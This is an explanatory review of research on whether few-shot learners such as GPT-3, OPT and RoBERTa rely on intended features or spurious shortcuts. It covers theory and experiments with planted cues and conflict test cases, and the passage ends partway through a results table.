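# Do few-shot learners use valid features or shortcuts? The evidence and how to test it

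## What few-shot learning is and how it can succeed for the wrong reason

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a small number of labelled examples, in most studies between one and a few dozen for each class (each possible answer). A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "positive" for a friendly film review or "heron" for a photograph of a heron. Conventional training of a language model for a new task takes thousands of labelled examples or more, so a system that needs only ten is easier to adapt and learns more as people do. But many different rules can fit the same ten examples. A system whose accuracy rises after seeing them may have learned the intended rule, or it may have learned something else that happens to go with the right answers. Its accuracy can look just as good in either case.

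### Three settings

The term "few-shot learning" covers three different procedures. In few-shot prompting, also known as in-context learning, a person writes worked examples, called demonstrations, into the text that a language model receives, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters do not change. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the method prominent in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, an OpenAI model. They typically gave it 10 to 100 examples, as many as its input could hold. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces their illustration, which opens with an instruction to translate English to French, gives three demonstrations (such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer"), and ends with the word "cheese", for which the model should supply "fromage". Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model prompted like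 this learns a task on the spot or recognises patterns from its original training.

Few-shot fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by earlier training. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to retrain on ordinary research hardware, on 16 positive and 16 negative film reviews. They added the words "It was" and a blank to each review, and trained the model to fill the blank with "great" after a positive review and "terrible" after a negative one. The model reached 92.7% accuracy on a standard set of reviews, compared with 81.4% for the usual way of fine-tuning, which puts a new, untrained classifier on top of the model.

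In few-shot classification, which comes from research on images, a system trains on many classes and then sorts items into classes it has never seen. The few labelled examples of the new classes are the support set, and the unlabelled items to sort are the query set. In a "5-way 1-shot" test, the system gets one labelled photograph from each of five new classes and must assign each query photograph to one of them, so random guessing scores 20%. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used a network that turns each image into a point in a mathematical space. It averages the support points of each class into a "prototype" and gives each query image the label of the nearest prototype. On miniImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs with 20 classes reserved for testing, the network scored 49.4% with one example per class and 68.2% with five.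 When a class has only one example, its prototype is that photograph's point, including whatever the network has encoded of the background.

### Intended features, spurious cues and shortcuts

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews with their labels. The two positive ones end in an exclamation mark and the two negative ones in a full stop. The prompt writer wants the answer to depend on the reviewer's opinion, which is the intended feature. The exclamation mark is a spurious cue because it appears only with the positive label in the examples but isn't meant to determine the answer. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, in this case "answer *positive* if there is an exclamation mark".

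Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, it dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout would never have revealed this, because all three rules classify those pictures correctly.

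Nothing in the pictures makes shape the intended answer, though people would call it obvious. Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, builds this into a formal definition. A task comes with a set of input features that are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between the answer and some other feature is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's example is sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, where the waterbirds mostly appear against water. The water is a spurious cue if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water becomes the intended feature and the bird's characteristics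 become spurious. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on the task someone intends, though researchers dispute what else a definition should require.

Waterbirds are found near water in the real world, so even a perfectly collected set of photographs would contain that correlation. Other spurious correlations come from how the data was collected, as when every waterbird picture in a set carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Accidental correlations of this second kind are more likely in small samples. Gao and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for a way to choose label words automatically, because searching over all possible words with only a few annotated examples would tend to turn up spurious correlations.

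*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys a good deal of evidence that prompted models take shortcuts. If the demonstrations in a prompt tie flowers to the positive label, for example, the model may misclassify a negative text that mentions flowers. The survey distinguishes cues that a model picks up in the demonstrations from preferences it brings from training, such as a leaning towards frequent label words. Brown and colleagues argued that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of its training data, and they counted it an advantage of prompting that the model never trains on a large but narrow dataset. That is a fair argument about the model's weights, which a prompt doesn't change, but a weaker one about its answers, because the demonstrations are themselves a very narrow sample.

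This concern extends beyond the models of 2020. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) addresses cases where the labelled examples may not distinguish the intended rule from a misleading one. It proposes stating the difference in plain language and turning that statement into an additional training objective.

The classic case of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% when nobody present did. He found that the horse was watching for a tiny jerk of the head that questioners made, without realizing it, when the taps reached the right number.

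### Natural language inference

Many experiments on shortcuts in language models use natural language inference. In this task, the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" answer). For example, the premise "The nurse phoned the plumber" entails "The nurse phoned somebody", contradicts "Nobody phoned the plumber", and is neutral towards "The plumber was at home".

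Much of the task's appeal is that it looks like a test of understanding. But a hypothesis that follows from a premise often repeats its words, so word overlap can be a strong indicator of entailment, as Song and colleagues note. This cue fails on "The plumber phoned the nurse", which doesn't follow from the premise even though all its words appear there. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set with many cases where such rules fail.

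Gao and colleagues also put natural language inference into their fill-in format, with a blank between premise and hypothesis for "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". With 16 examples per class, their model scored 77.2%, compared with 48.4% for standard fine-tuning. Part of this large improvement could come from word overlap, and we can't tell from the two scores whether it does.

### Agreement cases and conflict cases

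What would help is to know which test items the model gets right. With one intended feature and one cue, each of which can take two values, there are four kinds of item. For the exclamation marks they look like this:

| | Ends in an exclamation mark (goes with "positive" in the examples) | Ends in a full stop (goes with "negative" in the examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer liked the film | Agreement: "A joy from start to finish!" | Conflict: "A joy from start to finish." |
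| Reviewer disliked the film | Conflict: "No reason to watch it!" | Agreement: "No reason to watch it." |

The intended feature and the cue lead to the same answer in agreement cases and to different answers in conflict cases. All four reviews in the imagined prompt are agreement cases, so they cannot distinguish the two rules. A learner that follows opinion perfectly and one that follows punctuation perfectly both score 100% on agreement cases, but on conflict cases the first scores 100% and the second scores zero.

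Real learners are less clear-cut than that, and real test sets contain far more agreement than conflict, because whatever produced the correlation in the training examples usually shaped the test items too. An invented example shows how this affects a headline score. A test set has 900 agreement cases and 100 conflict cases, all of them reviews. Before training, a model scores 60% on both kinds. Two training methods then produce two different learners.

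| | Agreement cases (900) | Conflict cases (100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Shortcut learner | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Task learner | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The shortcut learner gets 855 agreement cases and 20 conflict cases right, for a total of 875. The task learner gets 720 and 80 right, for a total of 800. Anyone who reads only the last column will pick the shortcut learner and report a gain of 27.5 points, even though the method made the model much worse at telling opinion apart from punctuation.

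Which learner scores higher depends on the proportion of agreement cases. If 80% of cases were agreement cases instead of 90%, both learners would score 80% overall. If half were, the shortcut learner would fall to 57.5%, below where it started, while the task learner would stay at 80%.

The model's 20% accuracy on the conflict cases is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. If these cases were merely hard for the model, its accuracy would drift towards 50%, and it had no special trouble with them before training. To score as low as 20%, it must usually be relying on the exclamation mark, or something that occurs with it, which predicts the wrong answer in these cases.

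The shortcut learner gives more right answers as long as the mix stays at nine to one, which may be enough for someone who sorts reviews from a single website. But the mix can change without warning, and the learner's accuracy can then fall. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

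### Three questions about a gain

Claims about few-shot gains tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether accuracy rose, what caused the rise, and whether the rise persists when the cue is removed or reversed.

Measuring whether accuracy rose takes some care with so few examples, because results can change dramatically depending on which examples are drawn. Gao and colleagues therefore averaged over five random draws. They also kept the labelled set they used for tuning settings as small as the training set, because a larger one gives a significant advantage and defeats the purpose of learning from limited data.

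The cause of a higher score is harder to establish. The model may have learned the task or a shortcut, or the demonstrations may have shown it what form the answer should take or which words to use as labels. They may also have brought out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. All of these can raise the score by the same amount, so to separate them an experimenter has to change one factor at a time and see whether the gain goes away.

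Removing a cue shows whether the learner needs it. When Pfungst put large blinders on the horse, it answered correctly in 6% of the trials in which it could not see the questioner, compared with 89% when it could. Reversing a cue shows whether it can override the intended feature, which is what a conflict case tests. Pfungst asked the horse to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and the horse tapped 14.

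A gain that survives both shows that the learner isn't relying on that cue, but it could still be relying on another. In the star and moon pictures, a test that scrambles position catches a network that goes by position but not one that counts white pixels. To catch the second network, the test would also have to vary the size of the shapes.

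## Why a few examples cannot settle which feature is meant

In the imagined prompt of four film reviews, only the positive ones end in an exclamation mark. Some coincidence of this kind is almost certain in so small a sample, because a text has a great many properties and the prompt has only a few labels for them to match.

### How often a cue fits by luck

A yes/no property that has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion, such as whether the word count is even, can match the labels of eight reviews by chance. If half of all reviews have the property, it is independent of the label, and the reviews are independent of one another, then it matches all eight labels with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. A property that runs exactly opposite to the labels is just as useful to a learner, so the probability of a perfect fit in either direction is 1/128. Out of 1,000 such properties, about eight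 will separate the positive reviews from the negative ones without error.

With four reviews, 125 properties fit the labels perfectly by chance, and with sixteen, usually none do. Rare properties are less likely to fit. If four labels are positive and four negative, a property that only a tenth of reviews have has about a 1 in 7,600 chance of fitting perfectly. But there are many common properties, including ones based on length, tense, topic and punctuation, and combinations of these.

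Coincidences fade quickly as the sample grows. Cues that really do go with the label, though imperfectly, last much longer. If a cue gives the right answer with probability *p* on each example, and the examples are again independent, it looks perfect in *n* examples with probability *pⁿ*:

| How often the cue gives the right answer | 8 examples | 32 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (irrelevant) | 0.004 | less than one in a billion | practically zero |
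| 90% | 0.43 | 0.03 | practically zero |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.006 |

A learner needs 29 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one counterexample to a cue that matches the label 90% of the time, and 299 if the cue matches it 99% of the time. Few-shot learning provides 29 examples at best.

A shortcut can realistically predict the correct label 90% of the time. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites a count by McCoy and colleagues in MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. Of the training examples in which the hypothesis reused the premise's words, 90% had the label "entailment". Eight such examples drawn at random have a 43% chance of including no counterexample.

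The independence assumption is also generous. If one person writes all eight demonstrations, that person's habits affect all of them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, built a simple model of such habits. A person draws examples from an unbiased source, but discards each negative example that contains a certain word with probability *r* and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share of positive ones then rises from one half to 1/(2 − *r*). The share is two thirds if the person discards half of the negative examples containing the word, and 90% if they discard eight in nine. Collecting more examples from the same person doesn't remove the bias.

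The person who writes the prompt also can't count on a statistical test to reveal the problem. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words for a link with the label, using a threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms from testing so many. In a task with two equally common labels, a word would have to appear 22 times, always with the same label, to pass that threshold, so a word that appears once in each of eight reviews could not pass.

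### What decides a tie

Machine learning researchers call a problem underspecified when several rules do equally well on the available data (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). The learner will still answer new questions, but since the examples don't favour any one of these rules, its choice must come from something it had before it saw them.

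Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this "something" a precise place in their account of prompting. They assume that every document in a model's training text comes from a hidden "concept" that shapes the whole document. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer which concept produced the document. A few-shot prompt uses the same ability. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model infers that the shared concept links names to nationalities, and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

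In this account the model's prediction is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

probability of a concept given the prompt ∝ prior probability of the concept × probability of the prompt under that concept

The first factor on the right is the prior, which comes from pretraining, and the second is the likelihood. For two competing rules, the formula reduces to a comparison of odds:

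odds after the prompt = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If both rules make the prompt equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Adding more agreement cases to the original four would not alter this.

A model can get better on average while this happens. Suppose, for example, that it gives the punctuation rule a prior probability of 10% and the opinion rule 1%, and spreads the other 89% over rules that fit the reviews badly. Agreement cases eliminate the badly fitting rules and leave the other two in their original ratio of ten to one, so the punctuation rule ends up with 91% of the probability. Accuracy on agreement cases rises sharply because both remaining rules get them right, but on conflict cases the model now gives the wrong answer with more confidence than before.

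One demonstration on which the two rules conflict can reverse the odds. Suppose one label in twenty is wrong under either rule. If the demonstration's label follows opinion, that label has probability 0.95 under the opinion rule and 0.05 under the punctuation rule, a likelihood ratio of 19. The odds move from 10 to 1 against the opinion rule to 19 to 10 in its favour, and a second such demonstration raises them to about 36 to 1.

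Xie and colleagues proved that the model's error becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that the intended concept is "distinguishable". Roughly, each example must separate it from every other concept by more than the confusion caused by the prompt's unnatural format, in which unrelated examples follow one another. If the source of the examples produces only agreement cases, and the punctuation rule predicts them as well as the intended concept does, that separation is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. For a complete tie, the two must predict the text of the reviews equally well, not only the labels, because the likelihood covers both. Xie and colleagues also showed that longer examples reduce the error, since the inputs carry information about the concept.

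Later theoretical work has kept this structure and refined it. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) splits the odds into one part from the demonstrations and another from everything else, including any written instruction. An instruction that is ten times as probable under the opinion rule as under the punctuation rule would cancel the ten-to-one preference in the example above, even without a conflict case. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) adds that verbatim repetitions of an instruction count only once, while each independently drawn paraphrase contributes evidence.

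Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, found that a model's uncertainty about which type of task it faces vanishes exponentially fast with only a few examples. But examples cannot separate two rules that give them the same probability. If conflict cases make up 1% of the examples, the odds between opinion and punctuation will typically not change until about the hundredth example, however fast they change afterwards. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes this difficulty by assuming that all demonstrations share a single task and that it is the one the query calls for. This is sensible for studying how demonstrations clear up ambiguity, but it leaves out demonstrations that are themselves ambiguous.

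Researchers disagree about whether language models are Bayesian. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) examines this using the martingale property. If one more example is drawn from a Bayesian learner's own predictions, its expected prediction after adding that example must equal its present one. *AutoElicit* (2024) summarises the evidence as showing that language models violate this property. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) lists rival explanations, such as the network carrying out a standard statistical procedure like least squares as it reads the prompt, and concludes that the theory isn't settled. It also reports a counterexample to the common inference that a model which does well at such tasks has learned a general procedure rather than a shortcut specific to its training distribution.

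The argument about ties still holds despite these objections, because it doesn't require the learner to follow Bayes' rule. Any learner that receives only cases where the rules agree has to choose between them on some other basis. A researcher who looks inside the model has the same problem. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for male doctors could then stand for the profession or the gender, and a researcher couldn't determine which from that data.

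### What makes a learner favour one feature

Calling a model's preference between features that fit the examples equally well a "prior" doesn't explain where the preference comes from. Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. The first is extractability, which is how easily each feature can be recovered from the model's internal representation. The second is how much evidence against the cue the training data contains.

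They measured extractability by training a classifier to detect a feature and computing its "minimum description length", the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has the model's representations. The faster the classifier learns, the fewer bits are needed. They measured the evidence against the cue as the share of training examples that contain the cue without the intended feature, and so have the opposite label to the one the cue suggests.

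Their first experiments used sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, while the intended feature varied. In the easiest version, the feature was the presence of the number 1, which is no harder to detect than the cue. In the hardest version, the first number had to equal the last. Detecting this took about 400,000 bits, compared with about 400 for the cue. The researchers trained a small network on 200,000 sequences in which feature and cue occurred together or not at all, and then replaced some of these with counterexamples. With the easy feature, the network stopped making errors when 0.1% of the examples were counterexamples. With the hard feature, it kept relying on the cue even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

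The same pattern appeared in language models that had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of 20 datasets, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample because it has the cue but is ungrammatical. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data at which a model solved the task almost perfectly. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the cue, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for the model BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the cue, the models used it even without counterexamples in the training data.

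That last result matters most for few-shot learning, since small samples often contain no counterexamples. If 1% of the examples in a source contradict the cue, 85% of 16-example samples will include none of them, leaving only extractability to determine which feature the model uses. But the experiments started from 2,000 examples, so applying the result to 16 is an extrapolation. Lovering and colleagues also note that they found a correlation and did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

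Preferences of this kind can change with pretraining. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned a language model on data that fitted a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well, and concluded that models can acquire helpful preferences through pretraining but need a great deal of text. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained networks specifically to learn from examples in their input, and found that the conventional training method leaves them susceptible to spurious features. If the training set contained only one task, the network stored that task in its weights and ignored the examples. Training on diverse synthetic tasks produced a network that could handle new tasks.

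In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use it. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They generated artificial data with two features and made one more available by amplifying its signal in the input. When two features are correlated, some reliance on the less predictive one is justified, so they measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier.

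When both features gave the right label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the class, a standard image network also relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks often rely on the background of a photograph, which usually takes up more of the picture than the object does.

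These networks had 3,200 training examples, enough in principle to measure which feature was more reliable. A learner with eight examples usually can't do this, because both features may well be 100% predictive in those examples, and then only availability distinguishes them.

Researchers still disagree about why networks favour some features over others. Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide two-layer networks with a standard approximation, the neural tangent kernel, and proved that the bias towards available features arises in networks with a common nonlinear component but not in purely linear ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the same approximation but finds that shortcut features can dominate linear networks as well, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Speed of learning may also matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided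 Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that early in training a network learns a frequent and strong cue faster than the intended feature.

These proofs are about training, which changes a network's weights, so they apply more directly to few-shot fine-tuning than to prompting. In prompting, any preference must exist before the prompt is given.

### Which correlations count as spurious

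In the reviews discussed so far, the exclamation mark is clearly a shortcut and the reviewer's opinion is clearly the intended feature. It is less clear whether a model is using a shortcut when it calls a review positive because the review contains the word "amazing".

Gardner and colleagues also count relying on the word "amazing" to classify film reviews as a shortcut. They define a "competency problem" as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label by itself, and they argue that language understanding is such a task. "Amazing" can appear under negation, in sarcasm or in a metaphor, and a competent reader takes the context into account. They therefore consider all simple correlations between individual words and labels spurious. They accept that someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately may find the word useful, but they are concerned with testing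 whether a machine understands language.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this puts very different correlations in the same category. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. On the causal view, the correlation with "pizza" is spurious because replacing the word doesn't change the label, a property Eisenstein calls counterfactual invariance.

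He used a toy grammar to show that neither criterion implies the other. If 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative, the name of the food is informative even though changing it never changes the sentiment. In a second example, four sentences are equally common. "It was delicious" and "it wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "it was disappointing" and "it wasn't delicious" are negative. "Delicious" and "wasn't" each occur in one positive and one negative sentence, so neither word alone reveals the label, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Gardner and colleagues' condition requires this exact balance for every word in a dataset, which almost never happens in real language.

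*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) takes a third position, arguing that many features that researchers call spurious do help to determine the label but aren't enough to determine it alone. Neither criterion works for these features, because the label isn't invariant to them and they are legitimately informative.

The choice of definition affects how one would test a few-shot learner. Someone who follows Gardner and colleagues would include negative reviews that contain "amazing" and conclude that a model that misreads them has taken a shortcut. Someone who follows the causal view would vary the food, the actors or the punctuation, and check that the answer stays the same. Eisenstein's position seems more practical for deciding which cues to remove, since it doesn't require a balance that language never has. But, as he acknowledges, someone has to know enough about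 the task to say what the label should depend on. The reviews with "amazing" remain useful for testing whether a model can combine words, which is separate from whether it relies on something irrelevant.

Whether more data will remove a correlation depends on where the correlation came from. In few-shot learning, it may exist in the world, result from biased collection, or be a coincidence of the small sample. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* excludes coincidences from its formal treatment by assuming that the draw itself adds no errors. More examples will remove a coincidence, but they will remove a collector's bias only if they come from a different source. A correlation in the world will remain even in a perfect sample, so a tester has to find or construct exceptions.

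### What the theory predicts for experiments

If this account is right, adding agreement cases to a prompt should raise ordinary accuracy without making the model favor the intended feature on conflict cases. Adding conflict cases should help, and a model should need more of them when the cue is much easier to extract than the intended feature. An instruction that names the intended feature should be able to partly replace conflict cases. Two models with different pretraining may generalize in opposite ways from the same prompt. If a cue fits by coincidence, drawing new examples should usually break the link, so experimenters can easily distinguish it from a cue that comes with the data source.

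None of this identifies which feature a particular model will prefer. Nobody can write down a large language model's prior, and researchers have to measure extractability for each model and feature. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) measured the feature preferences of GPT-3 models directly from their answers.

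## Experiments that plant a cue in text examples

Experimenters can create the ambiguity on purpose by adding a cue to ordinary labelled texts that share a particular label. They then test the model on conflict cases to see which feature it follows. They can also run the same model on the same texts without the cue, and attribute the difference in its answers to the cue.

### A meaningless sentence as the cue

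Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues in prompts with four demonstrations. They chose one label, such as "positive", and added a trigger to the end of every demonstration with that label. The trigger was either a common word (the paper gives both "water" and "movie") or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to the end of test items with the other label, which made those items conflict cases.

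The researchers tested two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and four sizes of OPT, which Meta released in 2022. The models classified film reviews (the datasets SST2 and MR), product reviews (CR) and possibly offensive social media posts (OLID).

On MR, the planted word lowered the larger GPT-2 model's accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The largest OPT model, with 13 billion parameters, did better and still classified most SST2 reviews correctly. Its accuracy started at 96.03% and fell by 20.63 points with the planted word and 33.72 points with the planted sentence, which reduced its correct answers by about a third.

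A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model treated the trigger as a cue. The extra sentence might have made the demonstrations less useful, or the test reviews harder to read. Tang and colleagues therefore tried each change by itself. For the 13-billion-parameter model on SST2 and the planted sentence, the results look like this:

| | Ordinary test items | Test items with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
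| Ordinary demonstrations | 96.0% | within 4 points of 96.0% |
| Sentence in the demonstrations of one label | 92.5% | 62.3% |

Other models showed a similar pattern. Triggers in the demonstrations alone changed accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than 5 points in either direction, apart from one gain of 6.44 points. Accuracy fell sharply only when the trigger was in both the demonstrations and the test item, so the models must have connected the trigger in the test item with the label that followed it in the prompt.

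The models may be copying rather than learning a rule about reviews. The trigger stood right before the label, so a model could produce the label by repeating whatever followed the same words earlier in the text. Trained language models contain circuits that do this. The results on position fit this explanation, since the fall was largest with the trigger at the end of the text and smallest with the trigger at a random place, although models also tend to give more weight to the end of a prompt. Copying does as much damage as a learned rule to someone who relies on the answers. But if the models are copying, these experiments overstate how readily they pick up cues other than repeated strings.

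Another result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models weigh evidence. In prompts of eight demonstrations, a trigger in only one did more harm than a trigger in all four that had the chosen label. Four examples of the link between trigger and label are better evidence for it than one, and if only one positive review has the trigger, the other three show that a review can be positive without it. Tang and colleagues take the result as a sign that models are remarkably good at spotting possible shortcuts, but it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

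The damage also shrank as the prompts grew from two demonstrations to eight. According to the Bayesian account, the added demonstrations shouldn't have helped, because they were all agreement cases. They possibly helped because the labels were the words "positive" and "negative", which are connected to sentiment but not to a stray sentence. More reviews with those labels may bring out the sentiment task, which the models already knew from pretraining.

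Rare words, random letters and symbols worked about as well as common words. Choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't protect the models, but scoring how much each word affected the answer did identify the cues. In the most realistic variant, the cue was text in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, and accuracy again dropped noticeably. Someone who takes positive examples from one source and negative ones from another could easily create such a cue without noticing.

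### Are larger models more susceptible?

Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more likely to exploit shortcuts. This has become the paper's best-known claim, but their data only partly support it.

Averaged over the three review datasets, the planted word lowered the larger GPT-2 model's score by 33.71 points and the smaller one's by 1.04. But the smaller model scored between 50% and 53% on ordinary reviews, about what guessing gives, so it had not learned the task from the prompt. A model that learns little from its demonstrations will also learn little about their cues, so the difference may only show that the larger model was using the prompt at all. The planted sentence did affect the smaller model, lowering its score on product reviews from 52.38% to 9.86%.

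The four OPT models make a fairer comparison because all of them could do the tasks. Averaging their published results over the four datasets gives these accuracies:

| OPT model | Ordinary items | Conflict cases, planted word | Conflict cases, planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
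| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

With the planted word, the largest model lost 19 points, while the others lost between 5 and 9. With the planted sentence, losses ranged from 29.5 to 32.9 points, with hardly any trend across model sizes. The largest model was still slightly more accurate than the smallest on these conflict cases because it started from a higher accuracy. On product reviews, the sentence lowered the smallest OPT model's accuracy by 49.76 points and the largest's by 34.58, the opposite of the claimed trend.

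The researchers report the same trend for a task in which the model had to extract a name or date from a sentence. For example, they put "##" on both sides of a film director's name in the demonstrations, but on both sides of an actor's name in the test sentence. However, the largest OPT model lost less than the smallest in all four of these comparisons.

So the evidence for a general effect of size is weak. A drop in accuracy is also a questionable way to compare models of different ability, because it depends on both how strongly a model follows the cue and how accurate it was to begin with. Reporting accuracy on conflict cases alongside the drop avoids this problem.

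### Two features that fit equally well

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* used features that occur in real datasets, unlike planted sentences such as "This is a shortcut.", which few people would put into a prompt. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight labelled "1" and eight labelled "0", in which two features always agreed. In one case, all texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all texts labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for opinion or for subject. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 cases where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

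They scored each feature separately. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to the text *x*, and *h*(*x*) is the answer that feature *h* would give, then

*h*-accuracy = number of test items with *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) ÷ total number of test items

If 900 of the 1,200 answers follow opinion and 300 follow subject, the accuracy on opinion is 75% and the accuracy on subject is 25%. The two always add up to 100%, because there are only two labels and the features disagree on every item. This score measures which feature the model follows, whereas the accuracy in the trigger experiments treats one feature as correct. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that answers "1" to everything also gets exactly 50%.

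The researchers compared the original GPT-3 model, Davinci, with Text-Davinci-002, a version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. One test paired opinion with final punctuation, much like the imagined prompt with the exclamation marks. Both models strongly tended to classify these reviews by opinion, and they did the same when the competing feature was length or the presence of the word "food". So even when two features fit the examples equally well, the model won't necessarily choose the wrong one. Pretraining had given these models a preference that happened to match what most people would intend.

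Davinci and Text-Davinci-002 preferred different features in natural language inference. The researchers simplified the task to "entailed" or "not entailed" and paired it with cues such as word overlap. When entailment and overlap disagreed, Davinci followed overlap in 69.5% of cases and Text-Davinci-002 in 39.2%. When the cue was the type of text (government documents or fiction), Davinci followed it in 87.9% of cases and Text-Davinci-002 in 28.7%. But when the cue was a negation word in the hypothesis, Davinci followed entailment in 58.1% of cases.

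Two models can therefore learn different rules from the same prompt, as the theory predicts. Training on instructions is a plausible reason for the difference, because it may have included similar tasks, but the two models also differed in pretraining data. In a fourth task, recognising toxic comments, neither model showed a clear preference.

### How far a prompt can change the preference

The same experiment tested four ways to make a model follow a chosen feature. The researchers replaced "1" and "0" with meaningful label words, added an instruction naming the feature, added a sentence to each demonstration explaining its label by that feature, or replaced half of the demonstrations with conflict cases. The table gives the average accuracy on the chosen feature before any intervention, and the change in percentage points after each one. "Usual task" means the task the dataset was made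 for, and "other feature" means the competing feature, such as length or overlap.

| | Davinci, usual task | Text-Davinci-002, usual task | Davinci, other feature | Text-Davinci-002, other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
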